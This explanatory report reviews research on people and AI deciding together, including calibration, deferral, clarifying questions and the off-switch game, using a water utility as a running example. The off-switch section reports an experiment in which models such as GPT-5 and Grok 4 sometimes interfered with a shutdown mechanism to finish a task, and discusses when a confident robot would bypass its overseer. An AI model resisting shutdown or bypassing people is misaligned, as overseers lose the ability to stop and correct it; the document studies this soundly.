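| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 78% | 59% | 69% |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence figures separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. Wording the explanations to match the models' confidence closed more than half of the gap between people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and the model's for GPT-3.5, and about a third of it for PaLM 2.

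Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across all three models, people's AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to have treated length as a sign of quality.

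The improvement from matched wording is less certain than the table suggests. Participants saw the phrases in a balanced mixture, not matched to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards discarded the ratings where phrase and confidence didn't fit. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's figures were 0.20 and 65%, which is still better than with ordinary explanations, but by a smaller margin.

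Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't raise their accuracy, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. They could only guess, whereas an operator who learns that a label is doubtful can order a water test.

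Mark Steyvers told UC Irvine that developers can train models to give explanations that help people gauge uncertainty. His experiment didn't train any models, but it showed that people respond sensibly to first-person hedges. All three models in the experiment are now old, and the gap may differ with current ones. Experiments with newer models have mostly tested other kinds of message, and some have measured the effect on decisions more closely.

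### Trust, agreement and accuracy

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question language models' answers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust the software and still check its labels, or distrust it but follow it because she has no time to check. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers often measure both trust and reliance by counting how often people agree with the AI. This count can't show whether people decided well, because agreeing with a wrong answer raises it too.

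*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured these outcomes separately. In one experiment, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The researchers picked questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and three of the four groups also saw something else.

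| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |

People who saw probabilities recovered from the AI's errors more often than people who saw only its answer, by 7.5 percentage points. They also agreed with its right answers less often, by the same amount. Since the AI was right on 60% of the questions, accuracy changed by

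0.4 × 7.5 − 0.6 × 7.5 = −1.5 points.

The probabilities left accuracy almost unchanged because they made people more doubtful about right and wrong answers alike. People recovered from more errors but agreed with fewer right answers, so measuring only one of these effects would have been misleading. With 20 people in each group, the small differences between the first two rows could also be due to chance.

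Trust was a poor guide to accuracy as well. People who saw probabilities reported slightly more trust than people who saw an expert's explanation, but answered fewer questions correctly. (The differences in trust between the groups were not statistically clear.)

### The best message depends on the task

In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's explanations did best by a wide margin. They were the only group more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

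The result was different for visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. In this experiment with 100 participants, people working alone got 24.6% right. Seeing the AI's answer, alone or with other information, raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw probabilities did best, but the differences between the groups with AI support were too small to be statistically clear. People who saw explanations from a language model recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities.

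A smaller experiment with 27 people added the AI's help in stages. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed at about that level when they saw an explanation or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation.

The difference plausibly arises because readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line and find the faulty step. An explanation of a trivia answer or a visual pattern may offer less to check, so people may judge it by how fluent it sounds. However, the puzzle experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the explanations and the answers shown with them, while a different network produced the probabilities and the answers shown with those.

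People also didn't use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top choice was far enough ahead of its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. They did this analysis afterwards, using the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, so the advantage may be smaller with new people and puzzles. But it suggests that a company with good confidence figures may gain more by using them to decide whether the person or the AI answers than by displaying them.

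The effect of a warning also depends on which part of an answer it covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more overall, apparently without helping them find errors. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked words had been verified. Giving one uncertainty rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

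Marking each relation stated in an answer, such as a link between a cause and its effect, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. This is worrying for a control room, where a warning is meant to make someone check.

### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set gives people a list of possible answers to check. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues gave some people conformal prediction sets and others lists of fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. The people with conformal sets were more accurate. They may have used the varying length of the sets to tell which cases needed more thought.

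Dongping Zhang and colleagues, also in 2024, found that for easy images, lists were no better than a single guess, and sometimes worse. Lists helped most with images unlike those in the training data, especially when the lists were short.

In a study of 2,751 people, Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez found that those who had to choose from the list did better than those who could ignore it. Requiring operators to choose from the list may suit the company's routine alarms, but it would be dangerous for the unfamiliar alarm, because the operator could not answer "none of these".

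### Passing the case on

Software can also withhold its guess and tell the person that the decision is theirs. Tests that use past opinions, such as CoDoC's, can't show whether this notice changes people's decisions. Two experiments found that it does, though the effects differed.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, a 2022 paper by Bondi, Koster and colleagues, used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. 198 participants decided whether each picture contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. The researchers chose 80 pictures that were too uncertain for a model to label itself, and on which its best guess was right exactly half the time.

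Each participant saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred to them, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. The published averages imply about 56% with the guess alone and 59% with both. The notice helped, but adding the guess removed most of the benefit. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they knew a picture was difficult, but they didn't record how long people took.

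The guess did harm because wrong guesses misled people more than right guesses helped them. Compared with no message, seeing only the guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures it got wrong. People already tended to do well on the pictures the model got right, so they had less room to improve on those.

If these two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would raise accuracy only when the model was right on more than 63% of the cases it passed to people (8.7/13.8). A model that passes along only its most doubtful yes-or-no cases may well be right less often than that. Bondi and colleagues warn that their results probably won't hold for every dataset, use or level of expertise. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice, but the guess affected them somewhat differently.

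*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome effect of the notice in a study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians treated written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. An AI model rated the likelihood of each condition separately. For one group of clinicians, the message "the model defers to you" replaced ratings that were likely to mislead, while the other ratings stayed on the screen.

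The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the AI's rating as likely to mislead.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's rating | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Notice that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad ratings brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the ratings. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance.

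Some clinicians may have taken the missing rating to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in the deferral group had first ticked a box acknowledging that the AI might or might not have predicted it. Or the conditions with ratings may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians.

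The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which ratings to hide, so the software withheld every wrong rating and only a few right ones. No working system could do this, and the results might be worse if the software showed some wrong ratings or hid more right ones.

The notice may have had different effects because each photograph required one decision, while each patient required three and the AI still answered some of those three. The company's alarm screen is more like the patient case. If it shows "sensor fault: unlikely", "burst main: likely" and "contamination: over to you", a tired operator could think contamination is the least likely of the three. A message such as "contamination: not assessed, test the water" would be harder to misread, though neither experiment included one like it.

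### A warning on every answer

A warning is useful only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose the company's software mislabels 10 of every 100 alarms. If all 100 labels have a warning, each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as with no warnings. If the software instead puts warnings on 20 labels, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones, the chance of error is 40% for labels with a warning (8/20) and 2.5% for the rest (2/80).

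Software that warns about every label has an AUROC of 50%, like the base-rate forecaster. A new user may still learn something about the system as a whole from a notice that "this system can make mistakes", but the notice can't help an experienced operator choose which labels to check.

A company that fears blame for unflagged errors has a reason to make its software warn too often. Suppose the software flagged 95 of 100 labels, including all ten errors. The company could claim that the software never missed an error, but only 10.5% of the flagged labels would be wrong, compared with 10% of all labels. The operator would learn almost nothing from the warnings, even if she read every one.

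### How people's confidence drifts towards the machine's

People's confidence in their own answers can also change when they see a machine's confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 alongside an AI model, then another 40 alone. They stated their confidence each time, and when working with the AI, they did so before seeing its prediction.

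The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its average confidence was 80.4%. While people worked with it, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to that figure. Their accuracy without the AI's help averaged about 64% and didn't change clearly between stages, so the shift didn't come from their getting better at the task. It made no clear difference whether the AI gave advice, took part as an equal or made the decision itself.

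Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved about 0.32 standard deviations closer to the AI's, compared with 0.53 for those who got no feedback. After the AI was removed, the shift was no longer statistically clear in the feedback group, but most of it remained in the group without feedback.

The drift can harm joint decisions that depend on comparing confidence, just as matched confidence did for the operator and the chemist. If the software is more accurate but the drift makes the operator equally likely to win a disagreement, the two together will do worse than the software alone.

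It also makes one opinion look like two, so a night manager who hears that the software and the operator both gave a figure of 80% may think they reached it separately. If the operator wrote down her estimate before seeing the software's, the software would not influence her view of that alarm. But participants in this study did the same, and their estimates still drifted over a series of questions. Regular feedback seems more promising, and the company could provide it by telling operators what laboratory tests later found.

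### Are people and AI better together?

Many companies keep a person involved in AI decisions because they expect the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

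Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because whichever scored higher in an experiment may have been partly lucky. It is still the relevant comparison for a company that could use only its software or only its staff.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, worse than the AI. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%, better than either. Vaccaro and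 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

Combining people and AI hurt performance on average when people chose between fixed options. It seemed to help when people created something such as text or images, though that gain was uncertain. Neither showing the AI's confidence nor giving explanations made a significant difference. Such messages could still help on some tasks and hurt on others, since an average can hide both. The results on LSAT questions and visual puzzles would lead us to expect this.

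These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may contain errors. But the pattern matches the earlier one, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

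The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In most of the earlier experiments, both made the whole decision and the person had the last word, so the person had to judge from a short message whether the AI was right. Dividing the work can avoid this. For example, the company's software could compare the alarm with thousands of old ones while the operator finds out what happened at the factory that evening. But the analysis shows only a correlation between dividing the work and better results, since the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways too.

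Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI's own performance. To find out whether its operators improve on the software, the company has to record the software's label and the operator's own judgement before either can influence the other, then compare both with the final decision and the laboratory result.

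## How should people and machines settle what an instruction leaves open?

Most experiments on joint decisions give people and AI the same clear question, such as whether a hotel review is fake. Instructions at work are rarely that complete. Suppose a manager tells the water company's agent to "fix the low pressure in the eastern district". She hasn't said how much pressure is enough, which valves the agent may touch or whether it may spend money. The agent can guess, look for answers in the company's records, or ask her. If it asks, it still does the rest of the job, whereas deferring would pass the whole decision to her.

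### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent is about to open a valve. There is a 60% chance that the manager would want this, in which case opening it is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the manager wouldn't, in which case opening it is worth −10. Leaving the valve alone is worth 0. Opening it at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.

If the agent asks first and the manager never makes mistakes, the agent will open the valve only when that is the right choice, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, she approves 80% of the good openings and 20% of the bad ones. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

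| Manager's chance of error | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once | Gain if the interruption costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Asking a manager who is wrong 40% of the time doesn't make an error less likely, because the agent's own guess is wrong just as often. If her chance of error is e and an interruption costs c, asking is better than guessing when 4 − 10e is greater than c. This is the earlier threshold for deferral, with an error cost of 10.

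Asking for permission can be less safe than doing nothing. Suppose wrongly opening the valve would mean a loss of 100 instead of 10. Opening it at once is now worth −34. Asking a manager who errs 20% of the time is worth 4.8 − 8 = −3.2, so the agent should leave the valve alone without asking. It should ask only if her chance of error is below about 13%, even if interrupting her carries no penalty.

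### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this kind of calculation to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

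With the first set of numbers, the robot's acting immediately is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6 if the person never errs. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, because the person pressing it is evidence that the action is a bad idea. The robot would have no such reason if it treated the press as a random event.

The gain from waiting is the smaller of the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off (0.6 × 10 = 6) and the harm it would suffer by acting immediately (0.4 × 10 = 4). Waiting is therefore better than the best alternative by 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a person who never errs, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

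A robot that is certain of an action's value no longer has this reason to wait. If it is sure the action is worth +10, waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time is worth only 8, so it would do better to bypass them. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

But the robot may be overconfident. Suppose it believes that opening the valve has a 95% chance of being right, when the true chance is 60%. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and asking the manager who is wrong 20% of the time is worth 7.5, so it acts. At the true chance, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 4, so asking would have been better. The argument for building machines that are uncertain about people's wishes therefore depends on that uncertainty being well calibrated.

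It also depends on how people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person who approves an action worth U with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more errors. This person errs mostly when little is at stake. Someone who errs 20% of the time when an action is worth 10 or −10 would err only about once in a million times when it is worth −100. Under this model, asking about the dangerous valve is worth 4.8, not −3.2. That seems too optimistic for the manager, who may not know that the valve supplies a hospital and so has no reason to be more careful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and allows any pattern of beliefs and errors. It finds that the robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

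In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon have the robot learn what a person wants from the person's earlier choices. They prove that a robot dealing with a fallible person will stay under that person's control only if it tracks its uncertainty about their wishes, which a robot using only its single best guess does not do. But tracking uncertainty isn't enough to keep the robot under control, as the manager with the 40% error rate shows.

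People can also seem more fallible than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers someone who has to choose between options they cannot rank. A board member might pick lower bills on Monday and more water in the river on Thursday. A machine that assumes she always has a preference will treat this as an error and place less value on asking her. If she can answer "I can't rank these", the machine gets accurate information about the decision instead.

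These proofs describe ideal machines that aim at what people value, and language models may not behave like them. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes priority. A written rule to defer to people therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will do so.

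### Finding the questions that matter

Some questions produce information without helping. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers reveals something about them but can't affect the choice, while asking when they need to arrive could affect it. The paper measures a question's value as the average result if the agent asks minus the average result if it carries on without asking, with both starting from the same point in the task.

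This value depends on the agent as well as the question, because an agent gains nothing from an answer it ignores or misuses. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use answers while a second component learned which questions were worth asking. On a travel-planning test, the combination scored 13.2 percentage points higher than the best competing method.

Programming allows a more direct test of whether an answer matters. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write programs that assume each of two possible answers, then check whether the programs behave differently. Suppose the water company asks for a program that counts the days on which average pressure fell below a limit. The instruction leaves open whether a day starts at midnight or at six in the morning, when the night shift ends.

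CONTRA first lists as many possible questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each. It discards questions that are unrelated to what the program should do or that the instruction already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer, such as midnight, and three that assume the other, such as six o'clock. It then runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs.

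An output counts only if at least two of the three programs written for an answer produce it, so one badly written program can't create a false difference. If the midnight programs report four low-pressure days for some input and the six o'clock programs report five, CONTRA keeps the question. It then asks the remaining questions one at a time, dropping any that earlier answers have settled.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones, allowing up to five questions per task. Another language model judged whether each question matched one on the test's list of needed questions. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5. ClarifyGPT, an older method, writes several programs from the same instruction and asks questions if their outputs differ, but the outputs can also differ because one program contains a mistake.

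| Method | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of needed questions it asked | Final programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 59% | 15% | 62.5% |
| ClarifyGPT | 20% | 29% | 64.0% |
| CONTRA | 50% | 37% | 64.6% |

When prompted directly, GPT-5.5 asked mostly sensible questions but missed 85% of the ones it needed to ask. CONTRA more than doubled the share of needed questions that GPT-5.5 asked, though the questions were modestly less relevant. But the final programs improved by only about two percentage points. GPT-5.5 may often have guessed the missing requirement correctly without asking, or failed to write a correct program even with the answer. A company that pays staff to answer questions should therefore measure both how good the questions are and how much the finished work improves.

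The test of behaviour also rejects some useful questions. Two programs may agree on every test input and still differ on one that nobody tried, such as the day the clocks change. With a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, removing the test raised the share of needed questions that were asked from 34.6% to 38.9%, but lowered the share of asked questions that were needed from 36.2% to 28.0%.

Even a relevant question can take too many attempts to settle. *ClarEval* (2026), by Li, Wu and Chang, measures how many turns coding agents need to recover missing facts. For the facts they recovered, GPT5-Coder took about 1.5 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder about 2.4. An agent can save turns by explaining in its question what each answer would change. For example, it could ask, "Tuesday counts as a low-pressure day if days start at midnight, but not if they start at six. Which do you want?"

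An agent may also be able to reuse an earlier answer. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether coding assistants can learn a user's habits from past sessions. For example, there are two standard ways to "normalise" data, and a user might always mean the same one. Learning that habit saves the user from repeating the answer, but the agent needs to notice when a new job calls for a different calculation.

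### A robot that asks about its next action

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, an earlier method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several possible next actions, and conformal prediction reduces them to a prediction set. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out, and if more than one is left, it asks for help.

Suppose someone tells a water company's robot to close the valve on Mill Street, which has two valves, and the cut-off keeps every action with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives the north valve 70% and the south valve 30%, both valves pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to close. At 90% and 10%, only the north valve passes, so the robot closes it without asking.

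KnowNo doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. The robot would ask which of two valves to close even if both cut off the same empty building, yet it would act without asking despite a 10% chance of cutting off a hospital. KnowNo works best when all mistakes are about equally serious, and otherwise the robot also needs the value-of-asking calculation.

### Why a coding agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often such questions come up in ordinary work. It analyses 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions from sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn is the agent's work until it finishes, asks something or a person interrupts it. The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

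| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
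| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. A product feature that makes Claude plan before it acts may also affect how often it asks.

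In the largest group of interruptions, people stepped in to supply facts or corrections, which suggests that the agent missed some useful questions. These figures don't show how many of those facts the agent could have known to ask for, and they don't include wrong guesses that nobody noticed. CONTRA's test can count missed questions because it starts with a list of what the agent should have asked.

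The study has other limits. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations. The data come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and most of the work was programming, where people can test the results fairly easily.

### Asking before the work depends on the answer

An answer from the user becomes less valuable as work proceeds, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). For example, an agent might spend thirty steps building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant financial quarters, not calendar quarters. In the paper's model, the answer loses value in proportion to the share of actions so far that depended on the missing fact, so if half of them did, it can be worth at most half of what it was worth at the start.

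They tested this by removing information from 84 tasks and giving it back at different points. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that something was missing. The table covers tasks in which agents used software tools or repaired code. It shows the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never given | Given at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
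|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, using tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, using tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, repairing code | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, repairing code | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Rule or limit, repairing code | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tool tasks, knowing the goal from the start raised success by 40 percentage points. Learning it 10% of the way through helped almost as much, but learning it 30% of the way through raised success by only 10 points. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should confirm the goal within their first few actions, but can wait until about halfway through to ask which data to use.

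The advice about goals is better supported than the advice about data. In the tool tasks, learning the data source halfway through raised success by only 3 points, compared with 24 at the start. In the code tasks, it raised success by 16 points halfway through, compared with 20 at the start. Even the latest answers raised success by at least 12 points in the code tasks shown here, although according to the paper's summary, any answer after the halfway point does worse than no answer. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so small differences may be due to chance. A third set of tasks, set in a simulated office, was so hard that the effect of timing was unclear.

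Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask their own questions in 100 sessions of office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently. Halfway seems late for questions about the goal, though timing had no clear effect on these office tasks.

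Asking every question at the start isn't ideal either, because an agent that hasn't looked at anything will ask for facts it could have found in a minute. The water company's agent could start by reading the pipe map and the latest sensor readings, since reading them changes nothing. It should then ask its questions before taking the first action that would be hard to undo or that much of the later work depends on.

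### Questions the person cannot answer

Sometimes the person giving the instruction doesn't know that anything is missing. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The payment records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so retrying would usually charge the customer twice. Asking the user whether to retry wouldn't help, because they haven't seen the records.

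Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that turned out to be necessary. The agent could have worked out 52% of the useful later requirements from the project, but it would have needed the user or some other source for the rest.

They then built 64 tasks with five requirements each. The user's first instruction covered at most two of these, but the agent could discover the others by reading records or running experiments. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with a complete one. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, instead of following it literally, raised their scores by 16 to 34 points, but they still fell well short of their results with complete instructions. In many failures, the model fixed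 the reported case but missed the general rule behind it.

An agent that treats every instruction as evidence may override something the person deliberately decided. If the manager forbids the agent to close a valve because a hospital is about to run a dialysis session, the pipe records may not show that reason. The agent needs to know which parts of the order are firm decisions and which are only guesses.

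### Writing an order that marks what is unknown

The manager's original order was "Fix the low pressure in the eastern district." She could rewrite it as follows, with invented details.

| Part | Order to the agent |
|---|---|
| Decided | By Friday, keep night pressure at every home on Hill Road above 1.5 bar. You may change pump times and the settings of valves 3, 4 and 7. Don't change anything else or spend money. |
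| You may assume | The pipe map is correct unless a reading contradicts it. If a demand reading is missing, use the same hour last week. List every assumption you used in your report. |
| Nobody knows | Why the pressure falls after midnight. The repair crew suspects a leak, but nobody has checked. Look for evidence for and against a leak, and don't report it as the cause unless the flow readings support it. |
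| Stop and phone the duty engineer | If pressure at the hospital falls below 3 bar, if a valve doesn't respond as the map predicts, or if you can't reach the target with these three valves. First return the valves to tonight's settings, unless that would lower pressure at the hospital. |

The "decided" row gives a goal precise enough to check and keeps the agent from mistaking the limits for suggestions. The "nobody knows" row shows that the manager doesn't know the cause and the crew only suspects one, so the agent should look for evidence instead of asking her or treating the crew's suspicion as fact.

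The manager can decide what the agent may assume by comparing the cost of a question with the average loss it would prevent. Suppose she answers questions correctly and each one costs £20 of her time. If a missing demand reading has a 20% chance of leading to a wrong setting that costs £30 to correct, asking prevents an average loss of £6, so it isn't worth £20. If an error in the pipe map has a 1% chance of causing £5,000 of damage, asking prevents an average loss of £50, so the agent should ask before relying on that part of the map.

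Stop conditions should name things the agent can observe. "Stop if anything seems wrong" has the weakness Li and Zhao found in "use judgement", because it doesn't specify what the agent should look for. But too many conditions would make the agent stop too often. If the order contained ten, and each had an independent 3% chance of stopping the work needlessly on a given night, the agent would stop needlessly on about 26% of nights (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The list also can't name a problem that nobody has foreseen. "Stop if a valve doesn't respond as predicted" is a useful condition because it can catch a problem whatever the cause.

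Researchers have tested parts of this advice. Gulati and colleagues' results support stating the goal at the start, and Liu and colleagues' results support telling the agent to check the instruction against the records. Fang and colleagues provide some evidence on reporting assumptions. They gave Claude Code a plugin that reviews its work and lists choices the instruction left open. Across 40 tasks, the plugin found 262 such choices, and the agent's own account omitted 116 of them.

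The plugin also made the agent's final reports more complete. The share of reported choices for which the agent stated what was unspecified, what it did and what else it could have done rose from 2.9% to 46.3%. But a language model judged these reports, and Fang and colleagues didn't measure whether developers who read them caught more mistakes.

None of these studies tested the order's four-part layout, the "nobody knows" row or the stop conditions, so the case for them rests on the reasoning above. The company could test them on a simulated pipe network by giving its agent the same jobs in ordinary prose and in the four-part form, with the same facts in both. In some jobs, the network should have a fault that the order doesn't mention, to see whether the agent stops.

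## Can the person who receives the hard cases handle them?

An instruction to "stop and phone the duty engineer" works only if the engineer has time to answer. Suppose the water company's software also checks 10,000 readings a day from customers' meters for signs of a leak. If it defers 5% of them and each takes four minutes to review, the reviews would take more than 33 hours a day. That would fill the working day of more than four people, before allowing for breaks, training and sickness.

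### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose a wrong answer about a leak costs £100, four minutes of a reviewer's time costs £2, and reviewers get 3% of cases wrong. Under the earlier deferral rule, a review is worth paying for when the software's chance of error is above 5%. The table divides the 500 readings above that threshold into three groups.

| Software's chance of error | Readings a day | Average saving per review | Total saving a day |
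|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 260 | £3 | £780 |
| 15% | 140 | £10 | £1,400 |
| 40% | 100 | £35 | £3,500 |

If the company has only two reviewers, each working eight hours, they can handle 240 readings a day. They should take the 15% and 40% groups, which saves £4,900 a day. The best threshold therefore rises from 5% to somewhere between 8% and 15%, although neither the software nor the reviewers have changed. The company still gets 86% of the possible saving with less than half the staff it needs.

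If the company leaves the threshold at 5% and the reviewers take readings in the order they arrive, they save about £2,700 a day. The queue grows by 260 readings a day, so after five days it holds more than five days' work. The reviewers could instead clear all 500 by spending less than two minutes on each, but if haste raises their error rate to 15%, the saving falls to about £200 a day.

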